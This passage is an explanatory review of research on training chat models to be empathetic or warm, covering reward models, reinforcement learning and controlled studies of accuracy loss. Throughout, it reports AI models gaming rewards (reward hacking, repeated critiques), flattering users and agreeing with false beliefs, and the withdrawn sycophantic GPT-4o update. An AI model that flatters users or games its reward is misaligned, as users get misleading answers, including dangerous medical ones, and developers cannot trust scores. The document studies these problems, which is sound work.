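Developers can also ask a model for empathy without training it, by using a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Shayegani and colleagues gave the small models their descriptions of the empathetic style as system prompts, then compared them with the adapters in conversations of 2, 6 and 10 turns. Judging by their reward models' scores, the system prompts lost much of their effect as conversations grew longer, while the adapters' effect changed least. The decline was greater for Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) than for Llama 3.

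The researchers think the conversation dilutes the prompt as it grows. A 500-word prompt makes up half of the text when the conversation is 500 words long, but only a tenth when it is 4,500 words long. An adapter changes how the model calculates every token, however long the conversation gets.

In one example, every version of the model received the same empathetic conversation about a cancer diagnosis, followed by a question about how certain immunotherapy drugs work. The unchanged model gave technical details and a reminder to consult a doctor. The version with a system prompt also offered reassurance at the end. The version with an adapter praised the user for learning about treatment, gave the details, and told them they were not alone and had the strength to make informed decisions.

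SENSE-7 users complained that chatbots' empathy faded in later turns, which is a reason to want more persistent empathy. But they also complained about repetition and often considered empathy irrelevant to a reply. Someone who has moved on to asking how a drug works might find more encouragement tiresome.

The comparison also favours adapters because they learned from GPT-4o's replies, while the system prompts relied on small models that follow long instructions less well. Part of the adapters' advantage may come from GPT-4o's skill, and a stronger model given the same prompt might keep up the style without training. A system prompt can also be changed in seconds, while changing an adapter requires new examples and more training.

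### Reinforcement learning on an empathy score

In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies and a scorer gives each one a reward. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. The developer needs a scorer that can judge replies no person has seen, but does not have to supply an ideal reply to each message.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, used this method to train PARTNER, a program that edits people's replies on the support site TalkLife. PARTNER chooses where to add or replace a sentence and writes the new one, or stops if no change is needed. The researchers first deleted the empathetic sentences from highly empathetic replies and trained the model to restore them.

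Most of the reward came from a classifier trained on EPITOME labels. Used alone, it could have encouraged PARTNER to add "I understand how you feel" to every reply. The researchers therefore combined four rewards:

reward = 1 × change in empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × specificity

The coherence reward favoured sentences that fitted the rest of the reply. The specificity reward favoured replies closely tied to the original post and encouraged variety.

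PARTNER raised empathy by an average of 1.64 points on the classifier's scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.75 for the prepared model without reinforcement learning. But these scores came from the same classifier that supplied the training reward, so Sharma and colleagues also asked six graduate students in clinical psychology to compare rewrites. The students found PARTNER's rewrites more empathetic than those of four other systems, but preferred rewrites by people with clinical training about 80% to 90% of the time. They preferred the full version of PARTNER to versions without the coherence or specificity reward only about 55% of the time, so those rewards made little visible difference to empathy.

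### A simulated user as the judge

PARTNER's classifier scored one reply at a time. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded whole conversations with simulated users. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, plays a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden goal, such as getting advice or just being heard. After each reply, it updates the user's emotion score, which ranges from 0 to 100, and writes the user's next message. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

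The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 500 scenarios. Its score on 100 new scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, and the share of conversations that ended with a very unhappy user fell from 76% to 9%. This model wrote out its thoughts before replying. A version trained without this step scored 61.7, and such models tended to fall back on stock reassurance such as "I'm here for you".

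Wang and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable", a term more often used for maths problems whose answers a program can check. No program can check whether a fictional person's feelings should score 60 or 70. The test scenarios were new, but DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, with the same eight kinds of goal. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and harder to please, the same trained model scored only 59.6.

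Other tests also suggest some improvement. In casual conversation, which was not part of the training, the model's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, and a language model rated it higher on five conversational skills. These judgements still came from language models rather than people. The trained model did about as well as before on tests of maths, programming and following instructions, but those tests don't show whether it would give a worried relative correct medical advice.

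After training, the model used "deep empathy" more than eight times as often and rarely gave advice. The researchers counted self-disclosure that agrees with the user's point of view as deep empathy, so part of the increase could be more agreement.

### Rewards that change with the conversation

In 2026, researchers mostly tried to make the reward more precise. *MICA* (2026) builds on EMPA's fictional users, tracking how far each is from having their cognitive, affective and proactive empathy needs met. It rewards a reply for reducing that distance. Suppose one reply moves an upset user from a distance of 10 to 9, while another moves a nearly satisfied user from 2 to 3. A reward based only on the final distance would be higher for the second reply, even though it made matters worse. A reward based on the change gives the first reply +1 and the second −1.

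Other projects vary the scoring criteria by turn or by user. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model, partly on human preferences, to write new criteria for each turn. Understanding the user's feelings might count most at the start of a conversation, and practical help later. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) has a reward model write criteria for each user, so someone who dislikes reassurance can get different replies from someone who wants it.

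*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply from three points of view, following Barrett-Lennard's empathy cycle. The supporter's score covers inner response and expression, the recipient's covers whether the empathy comes across, and a bystander's covers the overall quality of the exchange. In a blinded user study, people preferred PERM's approach 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 in Bradley-Terry scores.

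Separating what people noticed from what automatic measures recorded gives a more modest picture of the results:

| Study | Gain on automatic measures | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| BN and colleagues, TIDE | Replies more similar to Claude's | No overall gain: fine-tuned models won 22 of 48 comparisons |
| Shayegani and colleagues, adapters | 72.66% smaller gap between desired and perceived empathy | Only the original chatbots |
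| Sharma and colleagues, PARTNER | +1.64 on a scale from 0 to 6 | Better than other systems, much worse than trained people |
| Wang and colleagues, RLVER | 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 | No reported ratings of the trained model's empathy |
| Wang and colleagues, PERM | Training used three automatic scores | 70% preference in a blinded study |

PARTNER and PERM suggest that training can make a model seem more empathetic to people, but a large gain on an automatic score does not guarantee that people will find it more empathetic.

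### When training pushes a score too far

An empathy score is an imperfect estimate of how people would react. Shayegani and colleagues' general reward model correlated at 0.43 with users' ratings. If the relationship is linear, a conversation that scores two standard deviations above average should be only 0.86 standard deviations above average in users' ratings (2 × 0.43). The rest of its higher score comes from features that raise the score without pleasing users.

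Training makes this problem worse because it pushes the model towards high-scoring replies, including unusual ones. Among those unusual replies, the ones with higher scores may even get lower ratings from users. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the model exploits a particular flaw in the score.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a clear case outside empathy. The researchers trained a model to judge replies and write critiques, partly by rewarding critiques that resembled people's. Late in training, the model began repeating the same critique, and the reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final judgements fell. The researchers then had the scorer check for repetition first.

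Wang and colleagues argue that *RLVER* avoided reward hacking because the higher-scoring models did not succeed simply by writing longer replies. But a model could also raise its score by agreeing with the user. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. In another 132, the user wants critical analysis or help with self-reflection, so the training doesn't always favour agreement, but the model has to work out which kind of user it is talking to.

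*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) used RLVER's user profiles to vary the share of simulated users who wanted validation during training, then examined the trained models' replies to people who had been at fault and asked for honesty. Training with validation-seeking users shifted the study's measure by 0.174 compared with training without them. The measure never moved by more than 0.03 for models trained without them.

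The researchers also replaced the emotion score with another language model's rating of the whole conversation, but this did not remove the problem. The shift was still 0.131, even though that model was not given the user's hidden goal and its instructions did not mention agreement. It was given the simulated user's reactions, so a user pleased to be told they were right could still raise the rating.

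The users' opening messages showed little about what they wanted. A classifier could identify the goal with a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. A model that cannot tell these users apart may give replies that work reasonably well for all of them, so people who wanted honesty can get some of the validation that others wanted.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

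In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

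The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward could have made the model more agreeable. But OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, and it had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings.

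These ratings measured approval rather than empathy, so the case is indirect evidence about empathy training. It does show that human judges aren't enough to prevent over-optimisation. Before release, a small number of users tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. OpenAI's automatic behaviour tests also generally looked good, but its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

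A user can rate a reply within seconds, long before its consequences are clear. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could help if users discover that some advice was bad and their later ratings reflect it. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

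## Does training a model to sound warmer make it less accurate?

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update it withdrew, so the effect of a warmer tone can't be separated from the other changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of warmth in a controlled experiment, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They fine-tuned five chat models to sound warmer, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions. The warm versions were wrong more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The average gap was wider when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

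### How the researchers made the models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues filtered out unsuitable material, sorted the rest into six types, such as factual questions, creative writing and advice, and drew equally from each. They included refusals as one type so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests. The final set had 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies.

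GPT-4o rewrote every reply to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning, content and factual accuracy. The study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the full prompt. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", express empathy specific to their situation, validate their feelings, offer reassurance and use an informal style with an inclusive "we".

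The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faultless, up to about 6% of the 3,667 replies, or 220, could still have changed content, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size when a check finds no faults. One of the later controls gives better evidence that altered facts were not the problem.

The five models were GPT-4o, Llama-70b, Llama-8b, Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small. The researchers trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which adjusts all the weights, and trained adapters for the other four. They trained each model for ten epochs, or full passes through the data, and saved checkpoints (copies of the model) along the way.

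To decide which checkpoint to test, the researchers had each one answer 1,500 new prompts and scored the replies with SocioT Warmth, a metric that later proved poor at predicting which replies people find more empathetic. Scores rose steeply over the first two epochs and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two epochs. They chose this checkpoint by warmth, not accuracy, so they did not simply pick the one with the worst answers.

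Because the metric is weak, the human ratings matter more. People rated the fine-tuned models' outputs as warmer than those of the original models. The main article doesn't give the size of the difference, so it is unclear how noticeable the change would be to a user.

### Accuracy on four tests

Ibrahim and colleagues chose questions with known answers, where mistakes could do harm:

| Test | What it covers | Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
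|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge, from exam questions | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo, part of the MASK benchmark | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 500 | 4.9 |

The models replied in free text, as a chatbot would. The researchers also reworded the medical questions as if a relative were asking, so "A 15-year-old boy" might become "My brother, a 15-year-old".

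Some warm replies were evasive rather than plainly wrong. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) compares two replies to a user who asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model replied yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm version replied that opinions differed. The user had expressed no doubt about the landings, so the warm version was not echoing the user's view. Other warm replies endorsed a dangerous myth. The Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), describes a warm model that was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack and called coughing an "interesting response" that can sometimes bring relief.

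GPT-4o marked the answers. In the preprint's check of 235 answers, its marks matched one researcher's on 90.2% and another's on 86.0%, while the two researchers matched each other on 95.7%. Random marking errors would tend to shrink the gap between the warm and original models rather than create one. The gap could widen if GPT-4o misread warm replies more often than plain ones, but it had instructions to accept an answer if any part was correct, so a chatty opening should not have led it to mark a correct answer wrong.

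The 7.43-point average comes from a logistic regression that estimates how warmth fine-tuning changes the probability of a wrong answer, controlling for differences between models and tests. The simple average of the four rises in the table is 6.8 points, the same figure the article gives for plain questions.

### When the user is sad or mistaken

People who confide in a chatbot rarely phrase their messages as quiz questions, so Ibrahim and colleagues added short statements to the same questions, conveying the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. Sadness made the largest difference, widening the average gap between warm and original models to 11.9 points. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

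The preprint lists only five sad statements. All were general, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and unrelated to the question that followed. The experiment did not test messages like the one from the worried user, who is upset about the subject of their question, their mother's reaction to her blood pressure tablets.

In another version of the questions, the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In the preprint's regression, the warm models' error rate on these questions was 10.98 percentage points higher than the originals'. Sycophancy doesn't explain the whole gap, because the warm models' error rate was also 7.60 points higher when the user stated no false belief. The difference between the two gaps, about 3.4 points, is a better estimate of how much more the warm models deferred to the user.

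Ibrahim and colleagues also describe warm models as about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, which is a relative increase. In the preprint, when users stated a false belief, the original models were wrong about 24% of the time and the warm models about 35%.

The preprint also breaks the results down by model. These are the rises in error rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four tests:

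| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Every figure is positive, which is strong evidence that these warm models were less accurate than the originals. Sadness had a less consistent effect, widening the gap for three models but narrowing it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, so a developer shouldn't assume that a user's sadness will always widen it.

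The last column is closest to the case of the worried user, who is upset and has a mistaken plan. Warmth fine-tuning added 7 to 28 wrong answers per 100 messages of that kind, depending on the model.

### Where the "10 to 30 points" comes from

The article's abstract says errors increased by 10 to 30 percentage points, which seems to conflict with an average increase of 7.43 points. The range fits the larger gaps for particular models and kinds of message, not the typical gap. In the preprint's full breakdown, gaps run from 0.25 to 27.5 points, and only a little over a third are 10 points or more. Nearly all of these larger gaps come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

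News coverage has blurred this distinction. Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually*, presents 10 to 30 points as the overall increase, but then lists four test averages, all below 9.

Percentages and percentage points are also easy to confuse. On plain questions, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 8.15% to 12.24%. Out of 10,000 questions, it would get 815 wrong before warmth fine-tuning and 1,224 wrong afterwards:

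- The rise in percentage points is 12.24 − 8.15 = 4.09.
- The relative rise is 409 ÷ 815, or about 50%.

Both figures are correct, but "50% more mistakes" sounds much worse than "4 points". Rocher and colleagues' press release says warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", but the University of Oxford's summary with the same title, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, gives the range in percentage points. For GPT-4o, 30% more mistakes would mean an error rate of 10.6%, while a 30-point rise would mean 38%.

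The relative rise also depends heavily on the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. A rise of 5.4 points would more than double an error rate of 4%, while a rise of 8.6 points would increase an error rate of 35% by about a quarter. The relative rise averaged 60.3% over the four tests.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone. The model may forget facts, lose some of its safety training or start writing shorter answers. Ibrahim and colleagues tested several of these possibilities.

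Warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. These results make it unlikely that training had broadly damaged the models. Llama-8b also had the smallest rise in errors on plain questions, so its drop on MMLU does not seem to explain the main result.

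A multiple-choice test leaves little room for a chatty or evasive reply. A warm model might pick the right option and still fail to state it clearly in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features of a task make warm models less accurate.

Warm and original models refused the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark at similar rates, so a loss of safety training is unlikely to explain the warm models' lower accuracy.

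In the preprint's counts, two of the models refused far fewer medical questions after warmth training. The original Llama-70b declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts (the 500 questions in many variations), and the warm version declined 50. Llama-8b's refusals fell from 708 to 56. The researchers left refusals out of the error rates, so the warm Llama models were scored on some questions that the originals had skipped. If those questions were unusually hard, they would account for part of the two models' drop in accuracy on MedQA. They can't explain GPT-4o's drop, because that model's refusals barely changed (40 and 35).

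The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. A longer reply has more room to include the right answer, and each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. The 143-character difference would therefore explain only about 0.46 points of the gap. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth fine-tuning still raised errors by 6.99 points.

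**Training towards a cold style.** The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This tests whether fine-tuning on these conversations reduces accuracy whatever the tone, in which case the cold models should also have become less accurate. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They were lower than the warm models' error rates in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

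This control also makes it less likely that altered facts in the training data caused the warm models' errors. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes it introduced when writing the warm replies would probably have carried over into the cold ones, yet the cold models remained accurate.

The comparison between the warm and cold models is not perfectly even. The researchers had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate, which changed its weights less at each step and could have protected it from losing accuracy. Llama-70b became more accurate after cold training, so part of the accuracy gap between its warm and cold versions comes from that gain. Cold training also changes a model's tone, so a neutral control trained on the unaltered replies would have been a more direct test. Shi and colleagues later ran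 one.

The researchers also used a system prompt to tell the original Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o to be warm. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't make the model forget anything. Errors still tended to rise, but by less than after warmth training, and not for every model or test. When users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

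The preprint's averages for Qwen-32b and Llama-70b differ sharply:

| Model and type of message | Change in errors with a warm system prompt | Change in errors after warmth fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32b, plain question | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Qwen-32b, false belief | +9.3 | +13.2 |
| Llama-70b, plain question | −4.4 | +4.8 |
| Llama-70b, false belief | −0.5 | +4.5 |

For Qwen-32b, an instruction to be warm was enough to cause much of the loss of accuracy, especially when the user was mistaken. The same instruction made Llama-70b slightly more accurate, so its loss after fine-tuning must come from something the prompt did not reproduce, possibly a stronger form of warmth or a side effect of the training.

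Together, the controls are good evidence that ordinary damage from fine-tuning does not explain all of the 7.43-point difference, but they tell us less about how much of it comes from warmth itself.

### Two possible explanations

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from people. Friends soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other, so in human writing, affectionate wording often appears alongside a reluctance to disagree. A model trained to write more affectionately may therefore also become more reluctant to disagree.

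They also suggest that the preference training chat models go through before release may contribute. If raters tend to choose a pleasant reply over a correct one, the model may already have learned to put harmony ahead of honesty when the two conflict, and warmth fine-tuning could strengthen that tendency.

Both explanations fit the larger accuracy gap when users stated a false belief, because correcting someone risks upsetting them. Neither accounts as easily for the extra mistakes on ordinary trivia, where the right answer would disappoint nobody. The researchers did not test either explanation. Applying the same fine-tuning to a model that has never had preference training could help separate them. If that model lost just as much accuracy, the raters' choices could not be the main cause.

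### How far the results apply

Ibrahim and colleagues' main results come from four tests with clear right answers, so they don't cover questions like whether to forgive a sister or leave a job, which make up much of what people ask a supportive chatbot. The researchers do report early evidence that warm models also side with users too readily on personal dilemmas.

The researchers also don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has the same effect. They tested imitation of rewritten replies and, more briefly, system prompts. Large companies may use more elaborate training that protects accuracy better. But the researchers expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to use simple fine-tuning like that in the study, which would make the results directly relevant to those apps.

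The risk in practice could be larger or smaller than the experiment suggests. Its training data came from general conversations, and the more intimate chats that a companion app might train on could have a stronger effect. But messages that combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. The results also depend on how the researchers defined warmth and sycophancy.

The age of the models is another limitation, although the article doesn't list it. All five date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. The five show no simple trend of stronger models losing less accuracy. GPT-4o, the most accurate, had one of the smaller losses, but Llama-8b, the least accurate, lost almost nothing on plain questions.

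The study also measured only the models' answers, not what users did with them. Ibrahim told Dolan about follow-up trials in which people talked repeatedly with a sycophantic chatbot about personal dilemmas. The conversations felt good at the time, but over several weeks participants became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

### Warmth and perceived empathy

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, with signs of friendliness, sociability and trustworthiness. Perceived empathy is narrower in one respect, because the reader must also feel that the writer understands or cares about their particular situation. "Great question, let's work it out together!" is warm but shows no such understanding. A precise question about how long the mother has been dizzy could seem empathetic without sounding especially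 friendly.

Warmth and empathy overlap in this experiment because the rewriting prompt asked for empathy and validation as well as contractions, informality and "we". The preprint had "warm and empathetic" in its title, while the *Nature* version has only "warm", which better matches what the researchers measured. Their human check was about warmth, and they did not ask the people in a conversation whether they felt understood.

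Some evidence suggests that this kind of training also raises perceived empathy. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models using the same warmth instructions, and the warm version got the highest automatic empathy score in 17 of 18 comparisons, although users might not notice the improvement.

The warm models imitated replies full of reassurance and validation, so the accuracy results apply most directly to empathy training that rewards these. Training that rewards questions or accurate paraphrases could affect accuracy differently. If a model asks what the doctor said about the tablets, for example, the user's answer may even improve its advice.

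The more immediate danger for users is that a warm tone encourages trust. Ibrahim told Dolan the lesson is that a warmer answer isn't necessarily more accurate, not that "warmth is bad".

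## Is warmth itself the cause, and can the loss be avoided?

Ibrahim and colleagues trained warm and cold models but no neutral control. Shi and colleagues added one in October 2026 and concluded in their abstract, "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." A distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model trains on and the tasks it is used for afterwards. A model trained on long, meandering chats may get worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of those chats.

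### The same conversations in three tones

Shi and colleagues started from the same public collection, ShareGPT, but used 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the earlier study. They prepared three versions:

- **Unchanged:** ChatGPT's original replies, which make this the neutral control.
- **Warm:** every reply rewritten with the earlier study's warmth instructions.
- **Task-matched:** a direct tone for facts, maths and code, a firm one for correcting mistakes, a professional one for refusals and for medical, legal or financial matters, and a warm one for personal troubles.

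They fine-tuned three models on each version: Llama, Qwen and a DeepSeek-R1 model, all with about 8 billion parameters. Here are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Test and model | Before training | Unchanged | Warm | Task-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K), Llama | 39 | 25 | 41 | 30 |
| Maths (GSM8K), DeepSeek | 82 | 55 | 59 | 65 |
| Belief honesty (MASK), Llama | 50 | 34 | 42 | 70 |
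| Belief honesty (MASK), Qwen | 31 | 63 | 65 | 68 |
| Belief honesty (MASK), DeepSeek | 68 | 42 | 57 | 72 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA), Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA), DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA), Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA), Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| Safe replies (BeaverTails), Llama | 81 | 84 | 79 | 87 |

Training on the unchanged replies often lowered scores the most. Excluding the empathy test, the warm version scored higher than the neutral control in 16 of 30 comparisons (ten tests on three models), lower in 11 and the same in 3.

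Three of the tests measure factual accuracy and also appear in the earlier study: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the medical exam questions of MedQA. Averaging the changes on these three gives a clearer picture, in percentage points:

| Model | Unchanged | Warm | Task-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −5.8 |

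All three versions lowered scores by about 6 points, so tone made almost no difference on average. Warmth may have reduced Llama's and Qwen's scores by an extra point or so, but on DeepSeek the neutral control did worse.

The clearest sign that warmth itself lowers performance is on TriviaQA, where the warm versions of Llama and Qwen each scored 4 points below the neutral control, but this evidence is weak. A score based on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the task-matched Llama, which had learned to answer factual questions directly, did slightly worse than the warm one. Shi and colleagues also required an exact match with the reference answer on this test, so a correct answer could be marked wrong if it was paraphrased in a chatty way.

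The neutral control, training on ChatGPT's original replies, lowered all three models' empathy scores on CounselBench, a set of mental health questions. Qwen's score fell from 3.95 to 3.04 on a scale of 1 to 5. These models lost accuracy while becoming less empathetic, which is good evidence that this kind of loss doesn't require warmth.

### A smaller set built from the tests' own subjects

If the damage comes from a mismatch between the training data and the tests, training data closer to the tests should do less damage. Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples from ten sources chosen to match the abilities they were testing. GPT-4o wrote two versions of the replies, one in a uniformly warm tone and one in a tone matched to each source.

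On the three accuracy tests, the uniformly warm models lost an average of only 0.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the models given warm training on the larger set. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the better match between training and testing.

But the two sets also differ in other ways. The smaller one involved less than a third as much training. Its replies came from GPT-4o instead of an older version of ChatGPT, and some of its examples came from the training halves of the tests later used to evaluate the models, which could have raised their scores.

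The warm models may also have lost less accuracy because they became less warm. On CounselBench, warm training on the smaller set raised Llama's score by 0.14 and DeepSeek's by 0.09, but lowered Qwen's by 0.39. Training on the larger set had raised their scores by 0.81, 0.94 and 0.05 respectively. CounselBench is a narrow measure, with only 100 distinct questions, but its results give little reason to think the models trained on the smaller set were both accurate and much more empathetic.

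Honesty did suffer. Uniform warmth lowered the share of honest replies on MASK in all three models:

| Model | Before training | Uniformly warm | Task-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

This set had no neutral version, so some of the drop could have come from the examples rather than the tone. On the larger set, the warm models were more honest than the neutral control in all three cases, so warmth may not always reduce honesty.

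The comparison between the two tones is fairer because both versions used the same user messages. The warm models were less honest in every case. However, the firm examples came from material about sycophancy, and a firm reply to a mistaken user probably contradicts them more plainly than a warm one does, so the task-matched models may have learned to disagree as well as to sound firm.

Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that matching tone to task improves both empathy and reliability, but their results are more mixed. Task-matched training lowered honesty in two of the three models, Qwen's CounselBench score by 0.26, and Llama's score on a programming test by 11 points.

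Matching tone to subject would also be awkward for the user worried about their mother's blood pressure tablets. Their message is both medical and emotional, but each source in the training data had only one tone, and the medical sources were professional. A model that learned this rule well might send the plain, correct reply. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest choosing the tone separately for each message.

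### Warmth from a prompt alone

Shi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama eight different system prompts, with no fine-tuning. The minimal prompt banned emotional language, and another copied the earlier study's warmth instructions. Others asked for warmth only on emotional topics, or put accuracy first and warmth second. These are some of the scores, in percentages except for empathy:

| Model and test | Minimal | Uniformly warm | Warm on emotional topics | Accuracy first |
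|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 91.5 | 84.6 | 90.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 73.2 | 62.0 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, empathy (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 4.34 | 3.35 | 3.79 |
| Llama, maths | 39.0 | 64.6 | 35.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama, misconceptions | 74.3 | 57.9 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| Llama, medical exam questions | 55.0 | 42.6 | 61.8 | 58.6 |
| Llama, medical reasoning | 43.4 | 21.7 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
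| Llama, empathy (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 4.67 | 3.64 | 3.78 |

The uniformly warm prompt halved Llama's score on medical reasoning and lowered its misconceptions score by 16 points. Fine-tuning data can't have caused these drops, so they count against the abstract's conclusion. Some of Llama's losses on the multiple-choice tests could come from failing to answer in the required format, but the medical reasoning test allowed free text.

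The same prompt raised Llama's maths score by 26 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that its detailed instructions helped a weak model organise its work, so a warm prompt can change more than warmth. A shorter prompt that put emotional connection above everything else is therefore a useful check. It also lowered Llama's medical reasoning score, to 33.7%, while a prompt that was only friendly left it at 43.9%. GPT-4o-mini's maths score fell with each of four increases in warmth.

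Putting accuracy first made both models slightly more empathetic than the minimal prompt did, with little or no loss of accuracy on these tests. The gain in empathy was far smaller than with uniform warmth. Asking for warmth only on emotional topics was less reliable. It made GPT-4o-mini less empathetic than the minimal prompt did, even on CounselBench, where every question is emotional.

### Factual questions from emotional users

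Ibrahim and colleagues found the widest gap between warm and original models when the user sounded sad. Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to study emotional messages more broadly. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after the question, which gave 13,312 emotional versions.

Llama and DeepSeek were tested before fine-tuning and after training on the smaller set. The added emotion did not change the original Llama's average score across TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, but it lowered the warm Llama's by 2 points. It lowered the average for both versions of DeepSeek by 1.7 points. In the earlier study, by contrast, sadness had widened the gap for a Llama model of the same size from 0.2 to 13 points.

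The two results are hard to compare because EMOFACT averages over four emotions, two of these three tests are multiple choice, and the warm models were trained on the smaller set, which did little damage. Shi and colleagues did not run EMOFACT on the models trained on the 15,870 conversations, so the EMOFACT results don't show whether sadness makes ordinary warmth fine-tuning more harmful.

Emotional messages hurt medical reasoning the most. The original Llama's score fell from 43% to 29%, and to 17% when the emotional sentence came after the question. Llama sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The test counts that as a mistake, though it may be a sensible response to someone who has written that they are drowning in despair. Warm training reduced the drop to 4 points.

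Belief honesty rose with emotional messages in all six models, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion can make a model more careful. But on MASK, the user often asks for something false, such as an article arguing that the moon landings were faked. An unrelated expression of despair may raise the honesty score just by distracting the model from writing it.

### One run of reinforcement learning

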